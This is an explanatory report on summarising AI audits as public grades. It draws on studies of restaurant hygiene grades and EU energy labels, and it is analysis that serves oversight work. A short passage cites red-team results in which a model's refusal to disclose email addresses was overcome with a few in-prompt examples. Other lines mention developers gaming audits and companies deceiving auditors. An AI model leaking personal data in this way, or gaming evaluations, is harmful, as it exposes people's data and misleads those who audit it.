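# Letter grades, color codes and labels as public summaries of AI audits

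## From an audit report to a public grade

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI system, or of the company that develops it, against stated criteria. Auditors often work with information the company does not publish, and their reports can run to hundreds of pages. Most people who use, buy or are affected by the system will see at most a summary, such as a letter from A to E, a color, a row of stars or a graphic on a product page. Public bodies and private firms have long issued such summaries for restaurants, household appliances, nuclear plants and bonds, and several organizations now do the same for AI. Whether a summary informs the people who rely on it depends on its design and on how much the auditor could see.

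### What auditors examine and what the public sees

Auditors sometimes test a model directly, for instance by trying to make it reveal personal data or write malicious code. Audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, may also cover the security of a model's weights (the trained numbers that define it), the company's internal use of unreleased models, and how its managers decide that a model is ready. Each result, such as a failed test or a missing safeguard, is called a finding.

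Illinois is the first US state to require annual audits of frontier developers. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the requirement starts in January 2028 and applies to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) lists what the auditor's report must contain, including any material deviations from the law, a detailed assessment of internal controls, the audit's methodology and the auditors' conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and the state need not release the unredacted version under freedom-of-information law. The audit covers compliance with the statute, so a favorable summary will not by itself establish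 that a company's models are safe.

Redaction can remove much of the evidence behind an audit's conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its top-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) had already warned of findings kept secret under non-disclosure agreements and proposed a register of all audits, with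 at least a summary of each available to the public or to vetted applicants.

The problem will probably grow as auditors gain more access to AI companies. Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, but the heads of frontier companies have now committed to hosting evaluators with access like an employee's. More of what these evaluators see will be confidential, so the public will depend more on the published summary.

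A short summary would be useful even if audit reports were published without redactions, because few people would read several hundred pages. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child, or a small firm choosing hiring software, still has to decide. A grade shown when they are choosing lets them compare products, and it gives the company being audited a reason to care about the result. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) makes a related point, that published audits let journalists and policymakers take part in the debate without running the tests themselves.

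Some evidence suggests that publishing audit results can lead the audited party to change. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts how the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial facial-analysis products, including IBM's and Microsoft's, on a diverse set of faces. Their audit exposed bias that had gone unnoticed and led to fairer systems. But they published error rates for different groups of people, not a letter grade, so their case supports publishing results more than grading them. The usual model for grades is the restaurant hygiene card.

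### Five steps from findings to a symbol

Turning an audit into a grade takes five steps, each of which loses information. Someone has to choose the checks, score each one, combine the scores, divide the combined scale into bands, and give each band a letter or color.

When an auditor chooses the checks behind a grade, any risk that nobody tests is left out. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes the method of Eticas, an audit firm. The taxonomy lists three ways a model can leak personal data: it can repeat what someone entered into its context, reproduce training data, or mix up different customers' data. Eticas has tests for the first two. Its technical record includes an empty slot for the third, which is an honest way to handle the gap, but a letter grade can't show that a test is missing.

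Developers can also game this step by raising a grade without improving what it is meant to measure. They can train their systems to pass checks they know about, and if they have a say in choosing the checks, they can favor ones their systems will pass. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies under evaluation, in AI and other fields, have strong incentives to game audits and influence how auditors report them.

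Galdon Clavell and colleagues show how an observation becomes a score, using published benchmark figures on email address leaks by GPT-4-0314, an OpenAI model from 2023. The model disclosed the address in 0% of trials when its prompt contained no examples of such a disclosure, 51% with one example and 84% with three. Eticas converts these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. The severities don't show how few examples it took to overcome the model's refusal.

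The conversion also involves a judgment that readers cannot see from the number alone. Eticas assigns severity 5 to leaks of training data when the rate reaches 30%, but to leaks of prompt data only when it reaches 60%. It reasons that users who typed in the data have some awareness of the exposure, while people whose details were in the training data have none. The distinction is sensible, but another auditor could set different thresholds, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe the bands as a first-pass calibration.

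Suppose an auditor runs ten checks and scores each from 0 (best) to 5 (worst). To combine the ten scores into a single score, the auditor needs an aggregation rule.

| | Scores on the ten checks | Average | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| System Y | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 5 |

Both systems' scores add up to 10, an average of 1.0, so any scheme that grades the average gives them the same letter. But only System Y has a severe failure. If the failed check tested whether the system would help someone build a biological weapon, nobody would want to give X and Y the same grade.

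The median is also the same for both, at 1. Weights help a little. If the failed check counts three times, Y's average rises to 20 divided by 12, or about 1.7, while X's stays at 1.0. But the designer has to know in advance which check deserves the extra weight. Easy checks can also dilute an average. If the audit adds ten on which Y scores 0, Y's unweighted average falls to 0.5, even though Y still has the severe failure.

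The example matters most for tail risk, the risk of a very unlikely and very harmful outcome. Evidence of such a risk may be one bad result among dozens of good ones, and an average gives that result very little weight. Eticas therefore grades each area by its worst score. Averaging the three leak rates above would give 45% and hide that the model resists a lazy attacker but gives way to a slightly more determined one.

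Grading by the worst score has a drawback too. A third system that scored 5 on all ten checks would get the same grade as Y, and Y's developer could let its results on the other nine checks get worse without changing the grade. Fixing a moderate fault also wouldn't improve the grade while the severe one remained.

The fourth step sets thresholds, the scores at which one grade ends and the next begins. If the line between B and C is at 1.5, systems scoring 1.4 and 1.6 get different letters, while systems scoring 0.6 and 1.4 may share one. A public statement by Anthropic in August 2026 lost similar detail. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from figures in the private version of the same document. The public statement was accurate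 for that indicator but didn't show how close it was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Grades can also become saturated, meaning that nearly every rated product gets the top grade, so the grade doesn't help distinguish between them. This can happen if the designers set the thresholds leniently, or if products improve and the thresholds stay the same.

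In the last step, the designers replace the remaining numbers with a symbol, which brings associations of its own. Green suggests "go ahead", even where the band behind it meant only "no serious problem found". The designers can also choose between a grade, a color code, a label and a scorecard. A grade is one symbol from an ordered scale, such as A to E or one to five stars, that summarizes many findings. A color code shows the grade as a color, which often commits the rater to some action, such as more frequent inspections. A label is a standard graphic attached to a product. It can show several grades and a few measured values, so it may preserve some of the information lost in a single letter. A scorecard is a table that grades several companies or systems on several dimensions, so readers can do part of the combining themselves.

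A pass mark reduces the scale to pass or fail, sometimes with a conditional pass in between. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a pass mark for research done with AI. Auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of work to check whether they understood it when they approved it, then record a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.

### How sure the auditor is

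None of the five steps records how thoroughly the auditor examined the company. The scores for X and Y could come from an afternoon of prompting or from a year inside the company. The assurance level, meaning the depth of the examination and how much the auditor took on trust, is separate from the result. An auditor can be nearly certain that a company's safeguards are poor, or have only weak evidence that they are good.

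METR (2026) separated the level of risk from the strength of the evidence in a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey on model use had too small a sample and questions that were too coarse. The conclusion could still have been correct. A single letter grade could not have expressed both the level of risk and the weakness of the evidence.

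A January 2026 proposal for auditing frontier developers deals with this by defining four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states about itself |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial internal access to key systems; safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | That the areas sampled are typical and the company is not deceiving the auditor |
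| AAL-3, high | Ongoing, over several years | Full access to all models and relevant records; authority to examine any area of concern | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Training data, weights and computing hardware; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has an unknown evasion method or has tampered with the hardware supply chain |

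The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It rated AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. Its rough cost estimates run from $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement to several million dollars a year at the top two levels. Most grades in the near future will therefore probably rest on shallower audits.

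A careful AAL-1 conclusion might be that three weeks of testing through an external interface produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A green badge would leave out the length of the testing and the limited access. This can create false reassurance, which is confidence in a good grade that the underlying evidence does not support. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broad endorsement. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and has an interest in stricter rules for competitors, but the point holds regardless. Desai adds that the White House accord of September 2026 calls on developers to bring in outside assessors but does not define who qualifies as one. Some states have begun to address that gap. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes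 a new California law that sets up a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits.

Audit reports often omit the information needed to work out the assurance level, which could otherwise easily be printed next to the grade. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on how well they disclosed their context. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators had examined, but only 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Because of such gaps, a grade's designer may be unable to tell an AAL-1 result from an AAL-2 result.

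Even a well-founded conclusion becomes outdated, and Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Under the January proposal, a conclusion would lapse when the assumptions behind it fail. Each certification would specify the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it covers, and which future changes would count as material. If the company then gave the model a new tool or loosened a filter, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certification until a new review. A fixed expiry date would be simpler. Staufer and colleagues ask auditors to publish similar conditions, such as substantial further training, which they call obsolescence criteria.

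Nobody has yet settled how much an AI system must change before its grade is no longer valid. Financial auditors have working thresholds for what is material, but AI auditors do not. Under a strict rule, a developer that updates its model every few weeks would hardly ever hold a valid grade, while a loose rule could let a company keep displaying an A after replacing most of the system that earned it.

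## Restaurant hygiene grades

In many cities, restaurants must post a letter, score or symbol at the entrance that summarizes what health inspectors found. Researchers have compared these grades with records of inspections, sales and illness for more than twenty years, so they are one of the best-studied examples of a simple public grade. The early evidence was very favorable, but later work has undermined the claim that grades prevent illness and has shown that they change how inspectors score.

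### How an inspection becomes a letter

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show unsanitary restaurant kitchens. The Los Angeles County Board of Supervisors voted for grade cards a month later, and the rule took effect on January 16, 1998. Inspectors arrive unannounced. As Makofske (2017) explains in *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption*, a restaurant starts with 100 points and loses 1, 2 or 4 for most violations. It then displays the resulting letter grade in its window until the next routine inspection.

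New York City began grading restaurants in July 2010. Its inspectors add points for violations, so a lower score is better. According to *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* (Meltzer, Rothbart and colleagues, 2015), a public health hazard, such as food at the wrong temperature, adds at least 7 points. A critical violation, such as serving unwashed salad, adds at least 5, and a general violation, such as badly sanitized utensils, adds at least 2.

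| | Los Angeles County | New York City |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 to 100 points | 0 to 13 points |
| B | 80 to 89 | 14 to 27 |
| C | 70 to 79 | 28 or more |
| Worse than C | The restaurant posts its numeric score | No lower letter |

A New York restaurant that misses an A on its first inspection is inspected again within a month and gets a grade only then. An owner who contests a B or C before a tribunal can post a "Grade Pending" card until the hearing. Inspectors return after a year if the restaurant got an A, but after four months if it got a C.

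Because both systems add up points, several small faults can count as much as one dangerous one. Until 2017, a Los Angeles restaurant with two major critical violations, the most serious kind, lost 8 points and could still post an A. The county then began deducting an extra 3 points for that combination and an extra 7 for any restaurant that inspectors shut down. Either change is just enough to lower an otherwise clean restaurant to 89, a B. The changes help people who worry about rare, severe failures, although a B is still a mild grade for a restaurant that inspectors had to close.

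### The study that made grading famous

Diners can't usually see how clean a kitchen is, so a restaurant has little to gain from being cleaner than the law requires. Displaying a grade card in the window should give it more reason to improve. Jin and Leslie tested this idea in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, using the sudden introduction of grade cards in Los Angeles County as something close to an experiment. Each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could decide when to make posting mandatory. Until a city did so, its restaurants still received a card after an inspection but could choose whether to display it.

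Jin and Leslie combined the results of every inspection from 1996 to 1998 with confidential sales-tax records, which gave them quarterly revenue for 13,544 restaurants. They also collected data on hospital admissions throughout California for food-related illness and for other digestive disorders.

Jin and Leslie estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A took in about 5 percent more than it would have with a B. Neither result shows that kitchens became cleaner, since inspectors might have become more lenient, so the hospital data were important evidence. Hospitalizations for foodborne illness fell by about 20 percent relative to the rest of the state. Jin and Leslie calculated that diners moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole decline,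 and concluded that restaurants had improved their hygiene.

The 2003 study was very influential. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil made restaurant grading their leading example in a 2007 book on disclosure, and other scholars used it to argue for simple grades in other fields. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after the study appeared. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators cited the fall in illness in 61 percent of public debates over whether to adopt grades.

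### The outbreak before the grades

Ho and colleagues had accepted the result and worked on food safety for three years on that basis before they re-examined it. They extended the hospital data from five years to cover 1983 to 2009. They also collected the illness reports that doctors and laboratories must file with the state, which capture far more cases. In the late 1990s, Los Angeles averaged 213 salmonella hospitalizations a year, compared with 1,701 laboratory-confirmed salmonella illnesses.

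The longer record shows that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history struck Southern California and peaked around 1994, just before Jin and Leslie's hospital data began. The main source appears to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch, and egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules. Salmonella then declined across the region, including in counties that did not change restaurant grading. In Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, the rate fell by 41 percent in 1998, twice as much as in Los Angeles. The outbreak had not affected Northern California, so comparing Los Angeles with the rest of the state could make the end of the outbreak look like an effect of the grade cards.

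Ho and colleagues tested Jin and Leslie's model by running it on the other Southern California counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998. In a placebo test like this, a sound method should find no effect because there was no treatment. The model estimated changes in the logarithm of hospitalizations of −0.28 for mandatory posting and −0.32 for voluntary posting, compared with −0.31 and −0.27 for Los Angeles. A change of −0.3 is a fall of about a quarter.

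There was also a mistake in the model. Let F be the change in the logarithm of foodborne hospitalizations after 1998, and D the same change for other digestive disorders. The effect of grading should then be:

(F in Los Angeles − F in the comparison region) − (D in Los Angeles − D in the comparison region)

With the rest of Southern California as the comparison region, this is (−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09), or about zero. But the original model applied a single trend to both kinds of illness in the comparison region. Foodborne illness was falling there while other disorders were rising, so the single trend was a compromise of −0.05. The calculation became (−0.20 + 0.05) − (0.09 + 0.05), or about −0.3, so most of the apparent benefit came from assuming a shared trend.

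In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. They found a pronounced decline in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. They suggested this might be because the cards had also improved hygiene in neighboring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, thought this unlikely because Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York. The model also showed the full effect everywhere in the first quarter of 1998, when inspectors had not had time to visit most of the county's 20,000 restaurants. When Handan-Nader and Ho added just two earlier years of data, the effect disappeared.

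The outbreak is the better explanation, so the 20 percent figure that persuaded so many governments is not good evidence for grading. Grading may still have had some smaller effect on health. A few outbreaks cause most hospitalizations, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their improved methods would struggle to detect even a substantial benefit. Jin and Leslie's findings on scores and revenue still stand, since Ho and colleagues did not re-examine them.

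### Too many As in San Diego, too much noise in New York

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who co-wrote the re-examination, had doubted for some years that grades were reliable. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho 2012) analyzed more than 700,000 inspections from ten jurisdictions and focused on two cities whose systems failed in different ways.

Nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A, so the grades barely distinguished between them. The city's inspectors score restaurants out of 100 and give an A for 90 or more. *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias, 2020) shows a discontinuity in the 2011 scores at that threshold. The health code leaves so much to judgment that restaurants could hardly have cleaned their kitchens to exactly the required standard. Inspectors more likely used their discretion to avoid arguments. The practice dates back to at least 1980, when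 a San Diego inspector told a reporter that some colleagues would "give out a B for an 89" but that this inspector would usually just issue a warning.

New York's grades varied more, but they were inconsistent. A good score did not meaningfully predict how clean the same restaurant would be later. Meltzer and colleagues cite Ho's estimate that earlier scores predicted less than 2 percent of later results. Diners may see a card months after the inspection, so even a grade that was accurate on the day is of little use unless it gives some indication of the kitchen's current condition.

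Ho also found that grading diverted New York's inspectors from more serious health hazards to disputes over grades. According to Meltzer and colleagues, restaurants with a B or C were much more likely to get their scores improved on appeal once the letters became public. A posted grade therefore depends partly on whether the owner contested it.

Other studies of New York are more positive. Meltzer and colleagues found that scores at the final inspection, which decides the provisional grade, improved by about 4 points, or 17 percent of the earlier average, when grading began, and then by about a quarter of a point every three months. Scores on the first visit got slightly worse at the start, which suggests that some restaurants cleaned up only once a bad grade was imminent. Some of the improvement could also be due to inspectors becoming more lenient.

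The evidence that diners use the grades is stronger. Silver, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *What a Difference a Grade Makes*, followed more than 15,000 New York restaurants over 28 months and adjusted for their underlying compliance with the food safety rules. Restaurants with an A had higher revenue and were less likely to close than those with a B, while those with a C had lower revenue and were more likely to close. The grades may have moved customers from one restaurant to another without increasing the total. Meltzer and colleagues found no significant difference in revenue between restaurants that entered the system early and those that entered later in its first year, although Mayor Michael Bloomberg claimed in 2012 that restaurant sales had risen by $800 million under the policy.

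There is also some evidence of a health benefit. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports on a study by Melanie Firestone and Craig Hedberg, which found that Salmonella infections in the city fell by 5.3 percent a year relative to the rest of the state in 2011–2015, compared with the five years before grading. Ho's 2012 study had found no discernible reduction, but it came only two years after the policy began, so Firestone and Hedberg had more time to observe an effect. Their result is encouraging but far from conclusive, because they compared a city with the rest of its state, and that kind of comparison gave seriously misleading results in Los Angeles.

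### What happens just below an A

The cluster of San Diego scores at the threshold suggests that inspectors were rounding up, but restaurants might instead be doing just enough to earn an A. Makofske found a way to distinguish between these explanations using 140,163 Los Angeles inspections from October 2014 to September 2016, in which 90 was the most common score.

The test relies on eleven violations for which an inspector can take off 2 or 4 points, depending on severity. Suppose a restaurant has already lost 8 points when the inspector finds food at the wrong temperature. Taking off 2 points leaves it with 90 and an A, while taking off 4 leaves it with 88 and a B. A cleaner restaurant that had lost 6 points would get an A either way. An honest inspector should be no more lenient with the first restaurant than with the second, and if anything, the cleaner one should have the milder violations.

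Makofske found the reverse. Restaurants were 28 to 40 percent more likely to get the smaller deduction when it would earn them a better letter, and the pattern held for all eleven violations. It also appeared at the cutoff between B and C, though few restaurants would deliberately aim for a score just good enough for a B. About two-thirds of the restaurants that got an A in this way did so only once, whereas a restaurant that had worked out how to earn an A with the least effort should have been able to repeat it. The suspicious scores clustered in particular areas, which suggests that particular inspectors were responsible.

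The published version of the study, Makofske (2020), estimates that manipulation improved the letter in 27 percent of the inspections where the choice of deduction could affect it. Those inspections were a minority of the total. In the earlier version, there were 5,921 suspicious cases, or 4.2 percent of all inspections, but they were concentrated at the boundary between grades, where diners most need the letter to be accurate. The method also misses violations that inspectors saw but didn't record.

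Makofske calls this corruption, but the data don't show the inspectors' motives. Some may have taken favors, while others may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with someone they would have to visit again. *Grade inflation in restaurant hygiene inspections*, a 2020 study of 336,208 inspections by 493 Los Angeles inspectors between 2000 and 2010, links inflated grades to repeated contact between the same inspector and restaurateur. Handan-Nader and colleagues also cite work by Kovacs and others, who found more fudging at the threshold when an inspector had social ties to the restaurant.

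Rotating inspectors would make them less familiar with the restaurants they grade, and New York already assigns them at random. But rotation also makes differences in strictness more of a problem, because a restaurant's grade may change with the inspector. Similarly, an AI auditor who returns to the same developer every year will understand its systems better but have more reason to round its grade up.

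Makofske recommends posting the numeric score in place of the letter, so that an 89 looks almost the same as a 90. This would remove most of the reward for an inspector's small favor to a restaurant near a grade cutoff. It would also give diners more information, though they may not know how to interpret it.

### What diners think a score means

San Francisco posts numeric scores. In *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?*, Kim and Martin (2021) tested how well people understand them. In January 2020 they asked 1,149 Californians to imagine 100 restaurants with scores in a given range and guess how many had a high-risk violation. Participants also guessed how scores were distributed across the city. Accurate guesses earned a small bonus, and Kim and Martin checked the answers against 1,770 real inspections.

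Participants underestimated the danger at restaurants that scored between 71 and 85, and overestimated it at those that scored above 95. They seem to have assumed that scores were spread across the whole range from 0 to 100, although more than 99 percent of restaurants scored 71 or higher. A 75 is therefore near the bottom, even though it sounds respectable. Participants also overestimated how high restaurants ranked among their competitors, with the largest errors for scores between 86 and 90.

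The scores falsely reassured participants, who Kim and Martin estimate would have paid $2.87 less per meal, on average, if they had understood the scores correctly. Showing them how many restaurants fell into each range reduced that difference by only $0.81. Adding a description of what the ranges meant reduced it by $0.87, but also made people more worried about every restaurant, including the cleanest, whose risks they had already overestimated. The dollar amounts are rough because they are based on what people said they would pay in an online survey.

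A targeted warning may work better than a scale. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project with San Francisco and the review site Yelp. When Yelp began to show hygiene scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to the others. The researchers then added an alert that appeared only for restaurants with poor conditions and high-risk violations, and purchase intentions fell by a further 9 percent. Restaurants that had received an alert also became less likely to get another. Users could understand the alert without knowing how scores were distributed, and it drew attention to serious cases that a scale tends to obscure.

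### King County's attempt to do better

*Scores on doors* (2019), a review of the policy debate, supports mandatory posting as long as health departments do it properly. The health department in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, made a serious attempt to do so, working with Ho's group at Stanford for several years before it put up any signs.

*Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) describes a four-month trial in which half of a county's inspectors, chosen at random, spent one day a week visiting restaurants in pairs. The two inspectors scored each restaurant separately and then compared results. They disagreed about major violations in 60 percent of these inspections, even though they had seen the same kitchen at the same time and agreed on the risks. Inspectors in the trial detected 17 to 19 percent more violations and became more consistent, so the county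 made peer review a regular practice for all inspectors.

Several features of the rating respond to problems elsewhere. It counts only critical violations, which the county marks in red and which inspectors score more consistently than minor ones. It averages a restaurant's last four routine inspections, because one visit is a poor guide to the next and the analysts found little benefit in going back further. The county then compares each restaurant with others in the same ZIP code. The signs use the words "Excellent", "Good" and "Okay" together with a face.

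A fourth category, "Needs to improve", applies to any restaurant that the county has closed within the past year or that needed several return visits to fix its practices, regardless of its average. This adds a warning about the worst cases to a general rating, a sensible approach that designers of a grade for AI systems could copy.

The comparison by ZIP code was the most controversial part. Inspectors usually cover a particular area, so comparing neighboring restaurants helps correct for a strict or lenient inspector. Public Health Insider's *Food safety rating on a curve* (2017) explains that small differences between inspectors would remain even after training and could greatly affect a restaurant's rating. King County also argued that people tend to eat near home and want to know how local restaurants compare. Grading on a curve also prevents saturation, because not every restaurant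 can be above average. But two restaurants with identical records can receive different ratings in different neighborhoods, and "Excellent" may only mean better than nearby restaurants. Elected officials objected, and in Seattle Weekly's *How Good is “Good”?* the head of the food program, Becky Elias, had to defend the "complicated information behind what informs the sign".

The county also agreed to a randomized trial, the first of any restaurant grading system. The researchers could not randomize individual restaurants, because health officials can rarely trace an illness to a particular kitchen. Laboratories had confirmed the source in only 21 of 3,280 complaints between 2011 and 2016. Instead, the team divided much of the county into four regions with similar histories of foodborne illness and drew lots for the order in which the regions would get the signs during 2017. If the ratings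 prevented illness, cases should have fallen first in the regions that got the signs first.

Handan-Nader and colleagues found no clear evidence that King County's restaurant hygiene signs reduced illness. Reported illnesses rose by 0.15 per 10,000 people, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval extends to a reduction of about 7 percent, so a small benefit is possible, but one as large as was once claimed for Los Angeles is very unlikely. Hospitalizations didn't change noticeably either.

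A separate team of inspectors, who visited restaurants for 18 months without grading them or sending the owners a report, found no significant improvement in how staff handled food after the ratings were introduced. The county's regular inspectors, however, began to record far fewer of the critical violations that affect a rating, while their citations for minor ones stayed about the same. They had most likely become more reluctant to record violations that would count against a restaurant. Anyone who looked only at the official records would have concluded that the ratings had made food safer.

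The county had anticipated this problem, and its curve helps limit the damage. If every inspector in an area becomes equally lenient, restaurants there will still rank in roughly the right order, although the curve can't recover violations that inspectors didn't record.

The only hint of a benefit was that the county confirmed slightly more outbreaks after the signs went up. This may be because a code on each sign linked to a page on how to report food poisoning. But most of the increase came from the first region, where publicity about the launch or a norovirus outbreak from shellfish could also explain it.

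The trial covered only one county, whose rating system had an unusual design, and cities that post letters after one inspection might see different results. It also measured illness only up to early 2018, so it could have missed slower changes. But Ho and Elias had helped to create the system they were testing, which makes their disappointing results somewhat more credible. Handan-Nader and colleagues estimate that the health benefits would be worth about $220,000 a year in the most favorable case. Preparing the ratings took 5 to 20 percent of the food program's effort for two years, on a budget of $11 million. Ho and Elias still expected the county to keep the signs, because the public wanted them and the county executive supported them.

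## Energy labels on appliances

A refrigerator is easier to grade than a restaurant kitchen because a meter records its electricity use and a second laboratory can repeat the measurement. The European Union has graded household appliances this way since the 1990s, on a colored scale from A (best) to G (worst). The European Court of Auditors' *EU action on Ecodesign and Energy Labelling* (2020) cites a survey in which 85 percent of Europeans recognized the label and used it when shopping. Some AI labels copy its format, although trustworthiness can't be measured with a meter. Even though electricity use can be, the EU has had to reset the scale, and a court has struck down one label.

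### From kilowatt-hours to a letter

To grade a dishwasher, the manufacturer measures how many kilowatt-hours (kWh) one run of the eco program uses, then compares the result with a standard consumption for a machine of that size. A draft of the current rules by the European Commission (2018) gives this formula for full-width machines with at least ten place settings:

Standard consumption = 0.025 × place settings + 1.350

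Efficiency index = (measured consumption ÷ standard consumption) × 100

A lower index is better. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2017* (2019), a dishwasher gets an A if its index is below 32, a B from 32 to just under 38, a C from 38 to just under 44, and a D from 44 to just under 50.

A dishwasher with 14 place settings has a standard consumption of 0.025 × 14 + 1.350, or 1.700 kWh. If it uses 0.746 kWh, its index is 43.9 and it gets a C. If it uses 0.750 kWh, its index is 44.1 and it gets a D. The label also shows consumption per 100 cycles, which the European Commission rounds to a whole number, so a buyer would see 75 kWh next to both the C and the D. A third machine of the same size that used 0.646 kWh would also get a C, but its label would show 65 kWh.

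The letter also depends on size. A dishwasher with 16 place settings that uses 0.768 kWh gets a C, while one with 10 settings that uses 0.706 kWh gets a D. That makes sense for a household that fills the larger machine, but someone who lives alone and takes the better letter to mean lower consumption would choose the machine that uses more energy. Buyers can avoid this mistake by reading the consumption printed on the label, which is a good reason to show a measured value beside a grade.

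Other judgments in an index are harder for buyers to see. The European Court of Auditors describes a proposal to give refrigerators with several compartments a better rating than their electricity use would earn. These refrigerators use at least 20 percent more electricity than the average refrigerator, but they can keep food fresh for longer, and the European Commission wanted to reduce food waste. Consumer groups objected that the label would not show the correction, so buyers would not know about the higher running costs.

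### The plus signs and the reset

The first EU-wide labels, for refrigerators, appeared in the mid-1990s. The energy consumption of refrigerators has since fallen by more than 60 percent. As more models reached the top class, the EU responded in 2010 by adding A+, A++ and A+++ above the A. It was also tightening its minimum standards, which ban the least efficient products. Schleich, Durand and Brugger estimate in *How effective are EU MEPS and energy labels for cold appliances* that the new labels and standards together raised the market share of refrigerators rated A+ or better by about 15 to 38 percentage points in eight countries.

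The new classes soon filled up too, and the European Commission acknowledged that this had made the labels "significantly less effective". *How Effective are Energy Labels?* (Doganoglu, Grzybowski and Verboven, 2025) studies refrigerator sales in Belgium, France, Germany and Poland from 2019 to 2022. Before the reset, models below A+ were so rare that the paper excludes them from its analysis. A shopper could easily mistake an A+ for an excellent result when it was close to the worst on sale.

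The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2017) restored the scale from A to G. The new labels reached shops on March 1, 2021, for refrigerators, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions. The EU left the top class almost empty to give manufacturers something to aim for. The European Commission (2019) expected no dishwasher to earn an A at launch and estimated that most models would need at least ten years to do so. Refrigerators previously rated A+++ could now be rated anywhere from B to F.

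The reform also requires the Commission to rescale a label again if it estimates that 30 percent of units sold are in class A, or 50 percent in A and B, according to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation. The aim is to rescale about every ten years. A scale for an improving technology needs such resets, and agreeing on a trigger in advance is easier than persuading manufacturers to give up their As later. A manufacturer also knows what it has to do to earn a B, because the thresholds are fixed rather than set on a curve like King County's.

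Rescaling makes labels harder to interpret, because a letter means little unless readers know which version of the scale it comes from. Someone replacing an old A+++ refrigerator may think a new one rated D is less efficient when it is just as efficient. The kilowatt-hour figures on the two labels are not directly comparable either, because the EU also changed the measurement method. Retailers had 14 working days to replace the labels, but they could sell some discontinued models under the old label until the end of November 2021, so a shop could display both scales for nine months.

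The EU has also been slow to revise its rules. The Commission expected a revision to take about three and a half years, but the European Court of Auditors found that it took six years for refrigerators and eight for televisions and monitors. The last market data the Commission analyzed for the refrigerator rules were five years old when the rules took effect. AI models change much faster than refrigerators, so a grading scale for AI models would need a far quicker revision procedure.

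### Do buyers read the letter or the number?

In one experiment, about 5,000 households were asked to choose between refrigerators. Some saw a simplified label with only the efficiency class and annual energy use, while others also saw the annual running cost. Most participants valued a better class at more than the electricity it would save was worth, so they were reacting to the letter itself. Showing the running cost led more people to choose efficient models and made the letter less important. Many people probably don't know what a kilowatt-hour costs, so a measured value may help most in a unit they already use.

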